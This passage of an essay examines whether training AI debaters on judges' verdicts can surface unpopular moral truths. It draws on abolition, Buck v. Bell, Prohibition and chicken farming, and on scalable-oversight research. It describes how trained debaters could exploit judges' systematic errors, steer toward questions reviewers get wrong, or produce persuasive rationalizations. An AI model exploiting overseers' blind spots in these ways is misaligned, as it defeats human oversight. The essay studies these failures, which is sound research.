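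### Do later generations just approve of themselves?

Any generation that measures the past by its own opinions is likely to find that history was heading toward it. Suppose a society has opinions on many yes-or-no moral questions, and each opinion has a 20% chance of reversing in any century, purely at random. After *n* centuries, the expected share of opinions that match the original ones is

1/2 + 1/2 × (0.6)^*n*

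The same formula applies to past centuries. People today would find that their ancestors agreed with them on about 54% of the questions five centuries ago, 61% three centuries ago and 80% one century ago. This rise would look like steady improvement, and people in every other century would see the same pattern leading up to their own time.

Huemer's evidence about the direction of moral change is a partial answer. If opinions reversed at random, separate societies would eventually agree on only about half the questions, and changes of opinion about torture would be unrelated to changes of opinion about voting. The real pattern is more orderly, so chance is a poor explanation. But imitation and shared economic causes could also produce an orderly pattern, so this evidence doesn't show that opinions moved toward the truth.

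A better reply is to distinguish beliefs that have survived criticism from those that never had to face it. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that even our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except a standing invitation to prove them wrong. People have long been free to criticize the case against slavery, and it has not lost support. But the American South had laws against antislavery writing, so the survival of proslavery beliefs there was much weaker evidence that they were right.

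However, Bob could point out that eating meat has also survived criticism since ancient Greece. Mill himself warned that people stop understanding the grounds of an opinion that nobody disputes. Few people alive today have had to answer a capable defender of slavery, so today's near-unanimous opposition to slavery adds less evidence than its size suggests.

Another reply is that if people who have heard both cases, rather than only one, mostly change their minds in the same direction, that is a reason to trust the view they reach. This reason doesn't assume in advance which view is right. John Newton, for example, captained slave ships before he published a pamphlet against the slave trade in 1788. Far fewer people seem to have gone from opposing the trade to supporting it, although nobody has a complete count.

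Most people today learned as children that slavery was wrong and never heard a serious case for it, so they are largely repeating a judgment that others made. The most informative witnesses are people who changed their minds at the time. Even among them, some members of Parliament supported the 1806 restrictions to hurt France.

Experience can matter as much as argument. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) criticizes the amendment that prohibited alcohol in the United States for writing the ban itself into the Constitution, instead of only giving Congress the power to ban alcohol. This made the ban very hard for later legislators to undo, although they would know more about its effects. Americans repealed Prohibition in 1933, after living both with and without it. Their verdict deserves more weight than the original one because they had experienced both. The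 same reasoning gives no extra weight to the verdict of a later generation that has experienced only one arrangement.

### Truths that lose, and mistakes nobody has noticed

Mill denied that truth always defeats persecution, calling the idea "one of those pleasant falsehoods" that experience refutes. He claimed that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time. In his view, the real advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until circumstances let it survive.

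If Mill was right, an early defeat is weak evidence that a claim is false, and some true claims may not yet have had favorable circumstances. But he also thought that people are often as zealous for error as for truth. People can revive mistaken claims too, and some of those revivals will come when circumstances are favorable. Rediscovery helps the truth only if people are more likely to return to a true claim than to a particular false one.

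A verdict-based reward could interfere with rediscovery even without persecution, because a free-choice debater that has almost stopped giving the unpopular answer is unlikely to return to it.

Williams argues that our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He means serious wrongdoing that affects people or other beings on a vast scale and involves many members of society. Part of his case is that almost every past society did such things, often while thinking well of itself. The Romans, for example, considered themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they crucified people and kept slaves. Given this record, it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to get everything right.

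Williams also supposes that someone is 95% confident of each of 15 independent claims, such as that the country's high rate of imprisonment is not a moral catastrophe. The chance that all 15 are correct is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%, so at least one is probably wrong. Williams considers these figures conservative, because a full list of such claims would be longer and some would be more doubtful. But if errors tended to occur together, the chance that all 15 are correct would be higher than 46%.

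The argument assumes moral realism, as Williams acknowledges, so an antirealist can reject its premise. It also gives little guidance about any particular claim, because on his figures each of the 15 beliefs is still 95% likely to be correct, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.75. A debater that defended accepted opinion on all 15 questions would usually be right on most of them, but more likely than not it would defend a catastrophic mistake on at least one.

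A developer also cannot correct for this by favoring whatever most people reject because, as Williams points out, a society can err in opposite directions, for example by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. Animals may matter far more than people suppose. But if neither animals nor fetuses matter morally, a society may be pressing women to continue unplanned pregnancies for no good reason. Williams recommends faster intellectual progress and easily reversible policies, which is another reason not to freeze a judge.

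### A reform that won

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In the early twentieth century, many educated Americans considered it a progressive reform. In 1924 Virginia passed a law allowing certain state institutions to sterilize inmates whom officials judged to have hereditary insanity or "imbecility." Officials at one of these institutions sought to sterilize Carrie Buck, who was eighteen when a court heard her case that year. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order to sterilize her, eight to one, in *Buck v. Bell* (1927).

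Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, began by praising the procedure, which included notice to the patient, written evidence, a hearing before a board, and appeals to the courts. Then he argued from principles his readers already accepted. The state could call on its best citizens to die for the public good, he reasoned, so it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State." It could also compel vaccination, a principle he considered "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes."

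Buck's side objected that the law applied only to people in institutions. Holmes answered that a state may start with the people it can reach. Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons.

Alice's comparison between chickens and dogs has the same form as Holmes's comparison between vaccination and sterilization. Each starts from something the judge accepts and extends it to a new case. Both could persuade a judge who rewards consistency, so the judge can't tell from the form of the argument which extension is right.

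Buck v. Bell is an imperfect example of a lost debate because Buck had a poor advocate. Historians have found that her lawyer was a former director of the institution and a friend of the man who drafted the law, and that he called no witnesses for her. Some of the errors in the case were also factual, and debate should help most with factual errors. Holmes wrote that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," but Buck's daughter, the supposed third generation, later made her school's honor roll.

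Even so, eugenics persuaded many people besides the justices. According to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*, 31 states eventually had programs that sterilized almost 70,000 people in total, about 20,000 of them in California. North Carolina's program lasted until 1977. Later Supreme Court opinions have "all but expressly abrogated" the decision, according to the encyclopedia entry *Buck v. Bell*.

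A period's verdicts can therefore err in both directions. The London audience that voted in 1788 to keep hanging people for lesser crimes was too attached to an old practice, and the justices who approved sterilization in 1927 were too ready to accept a new one. A debater trained on the Court's decision would have learned to argue for sterilization. If a developer in 1910 had tried to counteract the public's attachment to tradition by giving debaters extra reward for proposing reforms, that would also have favored eugenics.

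In this case, the claim that people later accepted was that the state should have left Carrie Buck alone. It required no new moral idea, and its supporters were resisting a reform. A developer can't find such claims just by looking for the most radical position in a debate.

### The claims nobody remembers

People remember some once-rejected claims because they were later accepted, and mostly forget the rest. Ancient writers report that the followers of Pythagoras refused to eat meat or beans. Millions of people now support the case against eating meat, but almost no one objects to beans. The Shakers, a Christian sect, held that everyone should give up sex, and nearly everyone still disagrees.

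An invented example shows how much the forgotten claims matter. Suppose most people today reject 1,000 moral claims, 30 of which are right. A developer finds a feature that suggests a rejected claim is right, such as extending a principle most people already hold. This feature is present in 70% of the right claims and 10% of the others.

- Of the 30 right claims, the sign flags 21 and misses 9.
- Of the 970 others, it flags 97.
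- Of the 118 flagged claims, 21 are right, or about 18%.

This sign is useful for deciding what to investigate, because a flagged claim is about six times as likely to be right as a randomly chosen rejected claim. But if the developer rewarded debaters for defending every flagged claim, 82% of the claims they defended would be wrong.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. The table keeps the 70% figure and varies the others.

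| Right claims per 1,000 rejected | Right claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are right, if the sign wrongly flags 10% | Share that are right, if it wrongly flags 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 7% | 26% |
| 30 | 21 | 18% | 52% |
| 100 | 70 | 44% | 80% |
| 300 | 210 | 75% | 94% |

Later acceptance could itself be treated as a sign that a rejected claim was right. If 30 of 1,000 rejected claims are right, and later generations accept 70% of those but only 2% of the others, a late-accepted claim is about as likely to be right as wrong. Anyone confident that almost all late-accepted claims were right must think that wrong claims very rarely catch on, or that a large share of rejected claims are right. Eugenics and Prohibition both caught on but soon lost support, so acceptance that lasts for centuries is probably a better sign than acceptance that lasts for decades.

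A developer could estimate how often a sign that a rejected claim is right catches the right claims by trying it on abolition and women's suffrage, if they are willing to assume that those claims were right. Estimating how often it flags wrong claims is harder, because that requires a fair sample of the claims that failed, and few people kept records of those. Records of eugenics did survive, and it would have passed many plausible tests in 1910. It had educated supporters and scientific backing, it appealed to the welfare of future generations, and its defenders could present it as an extension of public health.

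## Is there a limit on what any reward computed from verdicts can favor?

Yes. If judges respond to true claims exactly as they respond to false ones, no reward computed from their responses can favor the true ones. This limit applies to every outcome-based protocol, meaning any training scheme that rewards the result of a debate, such as a verdict or a vote, rather than the steps of the argument. But debaters can often get judges to respond differently to a truth than to a falsehood, and then the limit doesn't apply. Whether they can do this for a moral truth that first seems wrong depends on what the judges are missing.

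### The argument

Suppose again that most people reject 1,000 moral claims, 30 of which are right, and that a developer holds a debate about each. Let *V* stand for everything the training system can observe about how the judges respond, including their votes, their confidence, how long they hesitate and how much the debate changes their views. The reward is some function of *V*, written *f*(*V*).

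Now suppose that *V* has the same distribution for the 30 right claims as for the 970 wrong ones, so each possible response *v* is equally likely either way:

P(*v* | true) = P(*v* | false)

To get the expected reward for defending a claim, multiply the reward for each response by the probability of that response, and add up the results. Since the probabilities match, the totals match too:

E[*f*(*V*) | true] = Σ *f*(*v*) P(*v* | true) = Σ *f*(*v*) P(*v* | false) = E[*f*(*V*) | false]

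The result would be the same whether the function *f* were a majority vote, an average confidence score or a large neural network. If a developer added a bonus for defending whatever the judges reject, debaters would get it for defending the 970 wrong claims as well as the 30 right ones.

Irving and colleagues mention a simple case of this. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. The judge may prefer the more eloquent debater, but would prefer the same one whichever way the coin landed.

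Comparing judges' responses to many different moral claims, some right and some wrong, avoids having to ask how they would respond if a particular true claim were false. That question may seem odd, since many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, so pointless cruelty is wrong in every possible world. The argument also works if "true" means only what the same judges would accept at reflective equilibrium, because what they would think after unlimited reflection can't affect the reward unless it affects how they respond now.

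### How much room this leaves

The two distributions will rarely match exactly. Suppose judges side with each right claim 45% of the time and with each wrong one 43% of the time. If the reward is 1 for winning a single vote and 0 otherwise, it is 0.02 higher on average for defending a right claim. For any reward between 0 and 1, this difference in average reward can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of responses.

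More votes make true and false claims easier to tell apart. With 10,000 independent judges per claim, a developer could reward every claim that gets more than 44% of the votes, which would sort about 98% of the claims correctly. This reward would therefore favor true claims even though every one of them loses its debate.

However, the developer would have to know that 44% is the dividing line and that true claims fall above it, which would require debates about claims whose truth they already knew. Real claims would also vary much more than those in the example. A useful reward therefore needs a response that differs between true and false claims, and a way to find out which difference indicates truth. Candidates for this response include judges' ratings of argument quality and the verdicts of later judges.

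Debaters can also help a judge distinguish cases that looked the same before the debate. An opponent can point to a mistake in a flawed proof, but a sound proof has no mistake to point to. A judge who had no idea whether the proof worked may therefore respond differently in the two cases.

### What the theorem promises

Irving and colleagues' theorem about PSPACE shows how far a weak judge can get this way. One can express any problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a moderate amount of memory, as a series of claims, objections and replies:

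∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

This means that there is a claim whose defender can answer each objection in turn so that, whatever the objections are, the judge approves at the end. Here *q* is the question, and *H* is the judge's rule for checking the finished exchange. The theorem lets us choose *H* to suit the problem.

One of the 2018 paper's examples is counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The 15 is correct, so Bob challenges the 11. Alice divides that range in two, Bob challenges the half with the false count, and after about seven divisions she is claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. For the primes up to a trillion, the same method takes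 about 40 divisions. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether one number is prime, but can correctly accept a total that would take far too long to count.

Now suppose the judge is convinced that 91 is prime. Alice can safely claim 26, because Bob can no longer win by steering the debate to 91. If she gives the true total of 25, Bob can steer the debate there and win. Making the debaters stronger only makes this mistake more reliable. The theorem is still correct, but the debate now determines how many numbers up to 100 this judge would call prime, rather than how many are prime.

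A real judge would probably accept that 91 isn't prime after hearing that it is 7 × 13, because most people trust multiplication more than their impression of a number. Debate can overturn a belief by appealing to something the judge believes more firmly, but not if the judge would keep the belief after hearing everything the debaters could say.

Later research made debate more powerful in theory, but it still depends on the judge. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in 2019, describes letting a debater question several copies of the opponent that can't communicate with each other. The debater can then show the judge any contradiction. In theory, this extends debate to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. In the chicken debate, Alice could ask one copy of Bob why it is wrong to crowd dogs into sheds and another why it is acceptable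 to crowd chickens, then show that the reasons conflict. This would help if Bob makes up principles as he goes, but not if he always says that a bird's pain hardly matters and the judge agrees with him.

### The same debate before two judges

Ruth and Frank buy cheap chicken and think the sheds are acceptable. Alice argues that the sheds are wrong because they cause a lot of pain to save people a little money.

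Ruth believes that pain is equally bad whoever feels it, and that cheaper groceries can't justify hurting anyone badly. But she has never thought that chickens feel much, so Bob says that a limping bird may not be in pain. Alice replies with an experiment published in 2000, in which lame chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did. If Bob can't find a flaw in the experiment, Ruth only has to decide whether the birds' choices suggest that they were in pain. If she decides they do, her own principles commit her to a conclusion she would have laughed at an hour earlier.

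Frank accepts the experiment too, but he thinks a bird's pain hardly matters. Bob doesn't need to dispute the pain, because he can say "It's only a bird," and Frank will agree. Alice can look for something Frank believes more firmly, such as that nobody should treat a dog this way. But if he answers that dogs are companions and chickens are food, and still thinks so after hearing everything she can say, she loses.

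History has examples of both kinds of judge. In 1835 William Henry Brisbane, a slaveholder in South Carolina, met an argument against slavery that he couldn't refute without rejecting his own republican principles. He later freed the people he had enslaved. In 1845 James Henry Hammond, a former governor of the same state, defended slavery and dismissed as absurd the idea that all men are born equal. An argument from equality could persuade Brisbane but not Hammond, because only Hammond was willing to give up the premise.

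### Assuming that the judges are good enough

Researchers who work on debate now openly state that it depends on the judge. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe to use for AI research. One of their main assumptions, "good human input," is that people, or models simulating them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. The sketch covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgments, so it provides no assurance about the debate over chicken sheds.

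A version of the sketch posted by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why this assumption matters. A debate's single line of argument stands in for a full process in which judges rule at the end of every possible branch. UK AISI expects random errors by the judges to cancel out during training, but systematic errors would not. Even the full process would produce the verdict that the sheds are acceptable if judges like Frank ruled on every branch.

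UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. It also warns that judges who see only the ends of branches may not notice when a word changes meaning. For example, Bob could use "humane" to mean painless in one part of his argument and legal in another.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers what to do if judges are wrong about some questions but nobody knows which. In his proposal, Alice tries to prove a statement, and Bob may overwrite the judges' answers on up to a small fraction ε of questions. Alice wins only if her argument still works.

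Suppose ε is 1%, and 1% of the questions people normally face are about how much animals' pain matters. Bob can then overwrite every answer about this. If Alice tries to prove that the sheds are acceptable, he overwrites the answer that a bird's pain hardly matters, and if she tries to prove that they are wrong, he overwrites the answer that it matters a great deal, so she can't prove either statement. This would prevent a confident mistake, but it wouldn't favor the true answer over the false one.

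The result depends on which questions the 1% refers to. In debates about chicken sheds, nearly all the questions that reach the judges may be about animals. If ε is a fraction of those questions, Bob can overwrite only 1% of them. Irving also warns that trained debaters might steer toward unusual questions on which people are often wrong, so a low error rate on everyday questions doesn't guarantee safety. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when AI systems do research, optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

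In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε without knowing the right answers. Irving replied that a developer could sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. It is hard to say how anyone would recognize progress on moral questions.

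### What the judges were missing

Late-accepted claims fall into four groups, depending on what the judges who rejected them were missing. Many belong to more than one group, and abolition arguably belongs to all four.

| What the judges lacked | Example | Can debate supply it in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact or argument already available | Evidence that enslaved people did not want to be enslaved | Yes, if the judges accept its premises |
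| A hearing for those affected | Judges who know nobody they recognize as gay | Partly |
| Experience that only reform could produce | Whether a sugar colony could survive emancipation | No, but it can make the case for a trial |
| A different basic value | Believing that a bird's pain matters | Not if the judges keep their value after hearing every argument |

**A fact or argument.** Slaveholders often claimed that enslaved people were better off than wage workers in the North. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson answers that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved. People could make this argument at the time, as Abraham Lincoln did in a private note in the 1850s. It suits debate well because a judge can check which way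 people were going without trusting either debater.

In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to keep punishing gay sex as a crime. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, had told one of his clerks that he didn't know any gay people. The clerk was gay but did not tell him. Powell later said he had probably made a mistake. The story comes up in Anderson's *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), where she argues that coming out was critical to the rapid change in opinion about gay people. It showed others that they already knew and trusted someone who was gay.

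An AI debater could have told Powell that he probably knew gay people and quoted what some of them had written, but it couldn't have been a colleague he already trusted. Anderson also thinks that powerful people can ignore criticism that has no consequences for them, so people without power have needed boycotts, strikes and escapes as well as arguments. A debate judge can vote and then go on as before. Chickens can't come out or organize a boycott, although the painkiller experiment shows that they can sometimes indicate what they want.

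The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he thought most enslaved people should wait decades for their freedom. He feared that immediate emancipation would wreck the economy and ruin the slaveholders. Anderson sees bias in this difference, and a debater might have exposed it by asking why only one group had to wait for its rights. But Condorcet could have answered that the economic risks were different. In the 1780s, nobody could point to the experience of a sugar colony that had tried immediate emancipation.

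The evidence came half a century later, when Antigua's planters freed about 30,000 people at once on 1 August 1834. Most British colonies first forced freed people to work as "apprentices." Antigua stayed peaceful. No debater in Condorcet's time, however skilled, could have cited this evidence.

Barnes and colleagues ran into a related problem with a physics question about slinkies. Videos showed what the slinkies did, but the debaters couldn't find a good explanation of why. The researchers don't expect debate to work when a debater can offer observations but no explanation. Abolitionists in the 1780s were in a worse position on the economic question, because they could explain why free labor should work but had no observations from a sugar colony. A debater could have established at most that nobody knew the answer and that one island should try free labor, and a judge who thought the experiment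 too dangerous would still have refused.

Experience can also be hard to interpret. Sugar production fell in several British colonies after emancipation, and in 1842 a parliamentary committee blamed the difficulty of getting steady labor and its high price. Planters could see this as failure, but a freed person who chose to grow food for their family instead of cutting cane might have called it success. In the abstract of *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson argues that experiments like emancipation are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. She finds that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States won more freedom by taking part than they would have gained from many white abolitionists' arguments.

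Anderson's account relies heavily on abolition, which she considers clear progress. She recognizes the danger of circularity, and says in the interview that she is looking for signs of moral learning that don't assume present beliefs are correct. She also grants that social movements are not inherently progressive, and suggests asking whether a movement speaks "truth to power." That question is a useful clue but not a reliable test, because supporters of Prohibition also believed they were fighting a powerful industry.

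Frank knows the relevant facts and has heard the chickens' side as well as anyone can present it, but he holds as a basic value that a bird's pain doesn't matter much. If no argument or experience would change his mind, debate can't convince him that the sheds are wrong.

If Frank would keep his view at reflective equilibrium, a verdict for Bob matches the target that debate's designers chose. But it is hard to tell in advance whether a value is basic. Someone may seem immovable until a debater finds the right argument, or until they have lived for a while under a different rule.

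### Grading the steps

A developer might try to avoid the limit with a process-based reward, which depends on the quality of each reasoning step instead of on who wins. But present-day people, or models trained to imitate them, would grade the steps too. If *V* includes every grade they give, the limit argument applies unchanged. Alice claims that a bird's pain matters. Frank would mark that claim as a mistake, so her training would penalize the step her whole case depends on.

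A computer can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't settle whether a bird's pain matters.

Grading each step separately could help when people would accept every step if they didn't know the conclusion. A grader who sees only one step can't reject it merely to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, so this could reduce belief bias. But it also makes it easier for a bad argument to succeed. Someone who saw only Holmes's premise that a state may require vaccination might approve it without knowing that he was about to use it to justify sterilizing Carrie Buck. An appalling conclusion can be a good reason to recheck the premises, but a grader who sees only one step doesn't know the conclusion.

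Steps can also be harder to judge than results. Irving and colleagues consider using a new pair of debaters for each step and scoring every pair separately, so that no debater has to defend an earlier one's lie. They point out that an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but may not know which moves were mistakes, even after the game is over.

Amplification, a related method, has much the same problem. A person divides a question into smaller ones, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. People supervise each step, so the result depends on which smaller questions they think to ask. Someone who divides the chicken question into questions about price, food safety and farm jobs could get a correct answer to each one and never find out whether the birds are in pain.

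## Would a different measure taken from today's judges do better?

A different measure could help when a true claim shifts some judges' views without persuading them. The most promising one is the change in judges' stated confidence. The gap between how people vote and how they expect others to vote might also help on a few questions. Neither measure would help if judges responded to true and false moral claims in exactly the same way, and both could reward claims that are unpopular because they are wrong.

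### Rewarding changed minds

A swing reward depends on how far the debate moves the judges, whichever side they end on. Suppose 10% of a panel think the chicken sheds are wrong before the debate and 30% think so afterwards. Alice, who argued that they are wrong, loses the verdict. But she wins the swing, because her side gained 20 points and Bob's lost 20.

This makes a big difference in training. Suppose Alice's reward is the change in her side's share of the vote, and debaters who give the same answer both get 0. The reform answer then earns 0.20 more than the status quo answer, whatever Bob does, whereas under a verdict-based reward it earns 0.20 less. With an evenly split starting model and *b* at 0.05, a free-choice debater trained on verdicts gives the reform answer about 2% of the time, while one trained on swings gives it about 98% of the time.

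Oxford-style debates between people already use this rule. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied 108 debates from the series Intelligence Squared, held in the United States between 2006 and 2015. Teams of two or three experts argued for or against a motion, and a live audience voted for, against or undecided before and after the debate. The winner was the team whose share of the vote rose more. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance," the side in favor gained 20 percentage points and the side against gained 5. Both could gain because some people had started out undecided.

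The winners took up more of the points their opponents introduced during the discussion, usually to challenge them. Zhang and colleagues could predict the winner up to 65% of the time from patterns like this, while the amount each side talked predicted no better than chance. This is mildly encouraging, since a good debater should answer objections. But the winners also got more laughter during the discussion, and the researchers had no measure of which side was right. In 30% of the debates, the sides' gains differed by less than 10 points, so a small bias in the audience could have changed many results.

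How a swing reward treats unpopular claims depends on whether the judges are well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the claims they consider 10% likely are right. A well-calibrated judge expects that, on average, a debate won't shift their view. If Ruth expected the debate to make her more sympathetic to Alice on average, she should already be more sympathetic.

Suppose Ruth gives each of 100 unpopular claims a 10% chance of being right, and 10 are right. The debates go well for 6 of the 10 right claims and for 18 of the 90 wrong ones.

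- When a debate goes well for a claim, she should raise her estimate to 25%, because 6 of those 24 claims are right.
- When it goes badly, she should lower her estimate to about 5%, because 4 of those 76 claims are right.

Her average estimate for all 100 claims is still 10%, but her average rises to about 17% for the right claims and falls to about 9% for the wrong ones. A verdict-based reward would penalize all 100 claims, while a swing reward based on her estimates would favor the right ones, even though she never considers any of them more than 25% likely.

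This only works if right and wrong claims fare differently in the debates, since otherwise Ruth would have no reason to change her estimates. Her estimates for unpopular claims would rise on average only if they had been too low to begin with, for example because she dismissed all such claims out of habit.

If every judge gives a claim a 10% chance before the debate, their estimates can still fall, but the claim's share of the vote can't, because nobody votes for it at the start. Similarly, under Intelligence Squared's rule, a side that starts with 90% of the audience can gain at most 10 points, while its opponent can gain up to 90. The rule therefore only partly separates the effects of the debate from the audience's prior leaning, although Zhang and colleagues write that it does separate them.

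In Carro and colleagues' factual debates, the switching rates were 35% toward the truth and 11% away from it. The table applies these rates to claims that 10% of judges accept at first, to suggest how large the ceiling effect could be. The last three columns give the chance that a free-choice debater defends the claim after training with *b* set to 0.05.

| Claim | Support after the debate | Trained on verdicts | Trained on swings | Trained on swings above the average |
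|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 41% | 13% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Wrong | 16% | 0.1% | 77% | 46% |

A debater trained on swings would defend the wrong claim about three quarters of the time. Some of the judges were probably guessing, and people who guess twice will drift toward an even split whatever the arguments. At these rates, any false claim with less than about 23% support would gain ground. Nearly everyone now opposes slavery, so a debater who defended it could win over almost the whole panel while risking very few existing supporters.

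The last column shows a possible repair, in which the developer subtracts the average swing for all claims that started out equally unpopular. The developer can calculate this average without knowing which claims are right, although the figures in the table assume that 3% of them are. Asking judges for probabilities instead of votes would also help.

Both repairs depend on right claims moving people more than wrong ones do, which nobody has measured for moral claims. If they don't, a swing reward scores a persuasive falsehood as highly as a truth. A judge who wants Alice to win can also cheat by pretending to disagree with her at first and then saying she changed their mind.

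### Asking who argued better

A judge can think that Alice argued better and still believe that she is wrong. If her reward depended on how well judges thought she argued, she could earn it even from judges who would never vote to close the sheds. Belief bias limits this, because people tend to rate an argument lower when they reject its conclusion, but a quality rating might still contain some information that a verdict leaves out.

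In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tested whether rewarding a model for good moral arguments would improve its moral judgments.

1. A larger model extracted 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, among them *Les Misérables*. The researchers used a logic solver to keep the 156 in which a character could fulfill either of two duties but not both.
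2. They paired each dilemma with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Gemma-4 4B, a small model, wrote eight arguments for each pairing from the perspective of the assigned theory.
3. The same model compared every pair of arguments in both orders and chose the better one overall, after considering their logic, their rhetoric and how well they dealt with opposing views. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
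4. Training reinforced the arguments that did best in these comparisons. A penalty discouraged arguments longer than the others in their group.

The model judged arguments written by people fairly well. In a test on 15,000 pairs of arguments that crowd workers had rated, it gave no consistent preference on about a third of the pairs and agreed with the workers on 78.5% of the rest.

They then tested the trained model's moral judgment on three other sets of questions.

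| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous scenarios that flipped when the options changed order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Replies to people seeking advice that were indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables for which the model chose the right moral from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

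The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. The reward favored words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of the language, and the model learned to use them more and "because" less. It also still tended to side with whichever person narrated the conflict.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach them, and that the easiest way to do so is to accept the premise in the prompt. This would be a serious fault in a debater that is supposed to find unpopular truths. Someone who asks how many chickens a shed should hold assumes that chickens belong in sheds, and Alice has to question that assumption to make her case.

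The overall pattern was the same when the researchers used invented dilemmas instead of dilemmas from novels, and when they let training act directly on the model's private reasoning as well as on its answers. In both variations, the model's answers favored the narrator more often than in the main version.

However, these results all come from one small model, trained once in each setup. The model judged itself throughout training, so the results may come from self-judging rather than from rewarding argument quality. No person evaluated its arguments. The competing arguments also didn't answer each other, so this wasn't a debate. The fable test counts only one moral per fable as correct, so a wise but unconventional answer would score lower. A larger model with human judges and a real opponent might do better.

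A reward for argument quality could keep a debater practicing the case for an unpopular truth, but it would do the same for a well-argued mistake, a further problem that better judges wouldn't fix. The training taught the model to argue for any assigned theory in the same confident style, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that this could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen in advance. Holmes's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* might have scored well for its style and organization.

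### Giving the people affected a vote

Another option is to keep the verdict and change who gives it. Kitcher, the philosopher who proposed democratic contractualism, considers exclusion a central obstacle to moral progress. In problems of exclusion, people complain about how others treat them, and those with power ignore the complaints. Kitcher draws on the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women and the growing acceptance of same-sex love.

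His remedy is an informed conversation among everyone affected, aiming for an outcome they can all accept. He thinks of progress as escaping from a problem rather than approaching a known ideal, so a panel could follow his method without first agreeing on what a perfect society would look like.

The history of the slave trade fits this account fairly well, since audiences in the London halls heard African speakers and the House of Commons did not. But the two groups also differed in other ways, including how much money they stood to lose.

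Adding affected people to a panel may not be enough to change the verdict. In 1867, 27% of the men who voted on Mill's amendment supported votes for women. If women had held half the seats and the men had voted the same way, about 73% of the women would have had to support the amendment for it to pass. If the affected people hold only a tenth of the seats, then even if they all vote for reform, about 44% of the other judges must join them for it to pass.

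A developer could give the affected group extra seats, or let its members explain their complaint to the other judges before the vote. Kitcher's standard goes further. It requires an outcome that everyone can accept, which gives each group something close to a veto. But abolition also affected slaveholders, and many would have used a veto to prevent it. Kitcher's method therefore asks the participants to judge which complaints are justified. That is sensible, but it again relies on the moral judgment of people who may be biased.

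Kitcher describes a second problem, false consciousness, in which oppressed people adopt the prevailing opinion and don't protest. Including them on a panel isn't enough to correct for this, since they will vote for the status quo. If the developer overrules them by saying they don't understand their own situation, the panel excludes them again. One criticism of Kitcher is that he expects too much of conversation, because shared habits tend to resist argument alone and people often change them only during a conflict.

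Chickens can't take part in the conversation, but *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, an essay on animals and justice, suggests giving them representatives. It starts from John Rawls's "original position," a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. The essay would include representatives of all sentient beings, who wouldn't know what species they belonged to. It quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who points out that young children can't make moral choices either, yet we still consider their interests.

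Opponents ask why representation should stop at animals rather than extend to plants, microorganisms or ancient buildings. Sentience seems a reasonable place to stop, because a building has no experiences for anyone to represent. But representing every sentient being equally still assumes much of what Alice is arguing for.

The representative also has to decide how to vote, so the vote reflects a person's opinion about chickens. If the sheds closed, most of the birds that would have lived in them would never exist. A representative who thinks life in a shed is worse than no life at all would vote to close them, while one who thinks it is slightly better might vote to keep them open.

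Future people raise a similar difficulty. Barrett and Schmidt note in *Longtermist political philosophy* that future people cannot speak for their own interests through politics or markets. Their representatives on a panel would be people alive today. These representatives might give more weight to the distant future than other judges would, but they would probably share most of the moral beliefs of their own time.

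### Looking for answers that are more popular than expected

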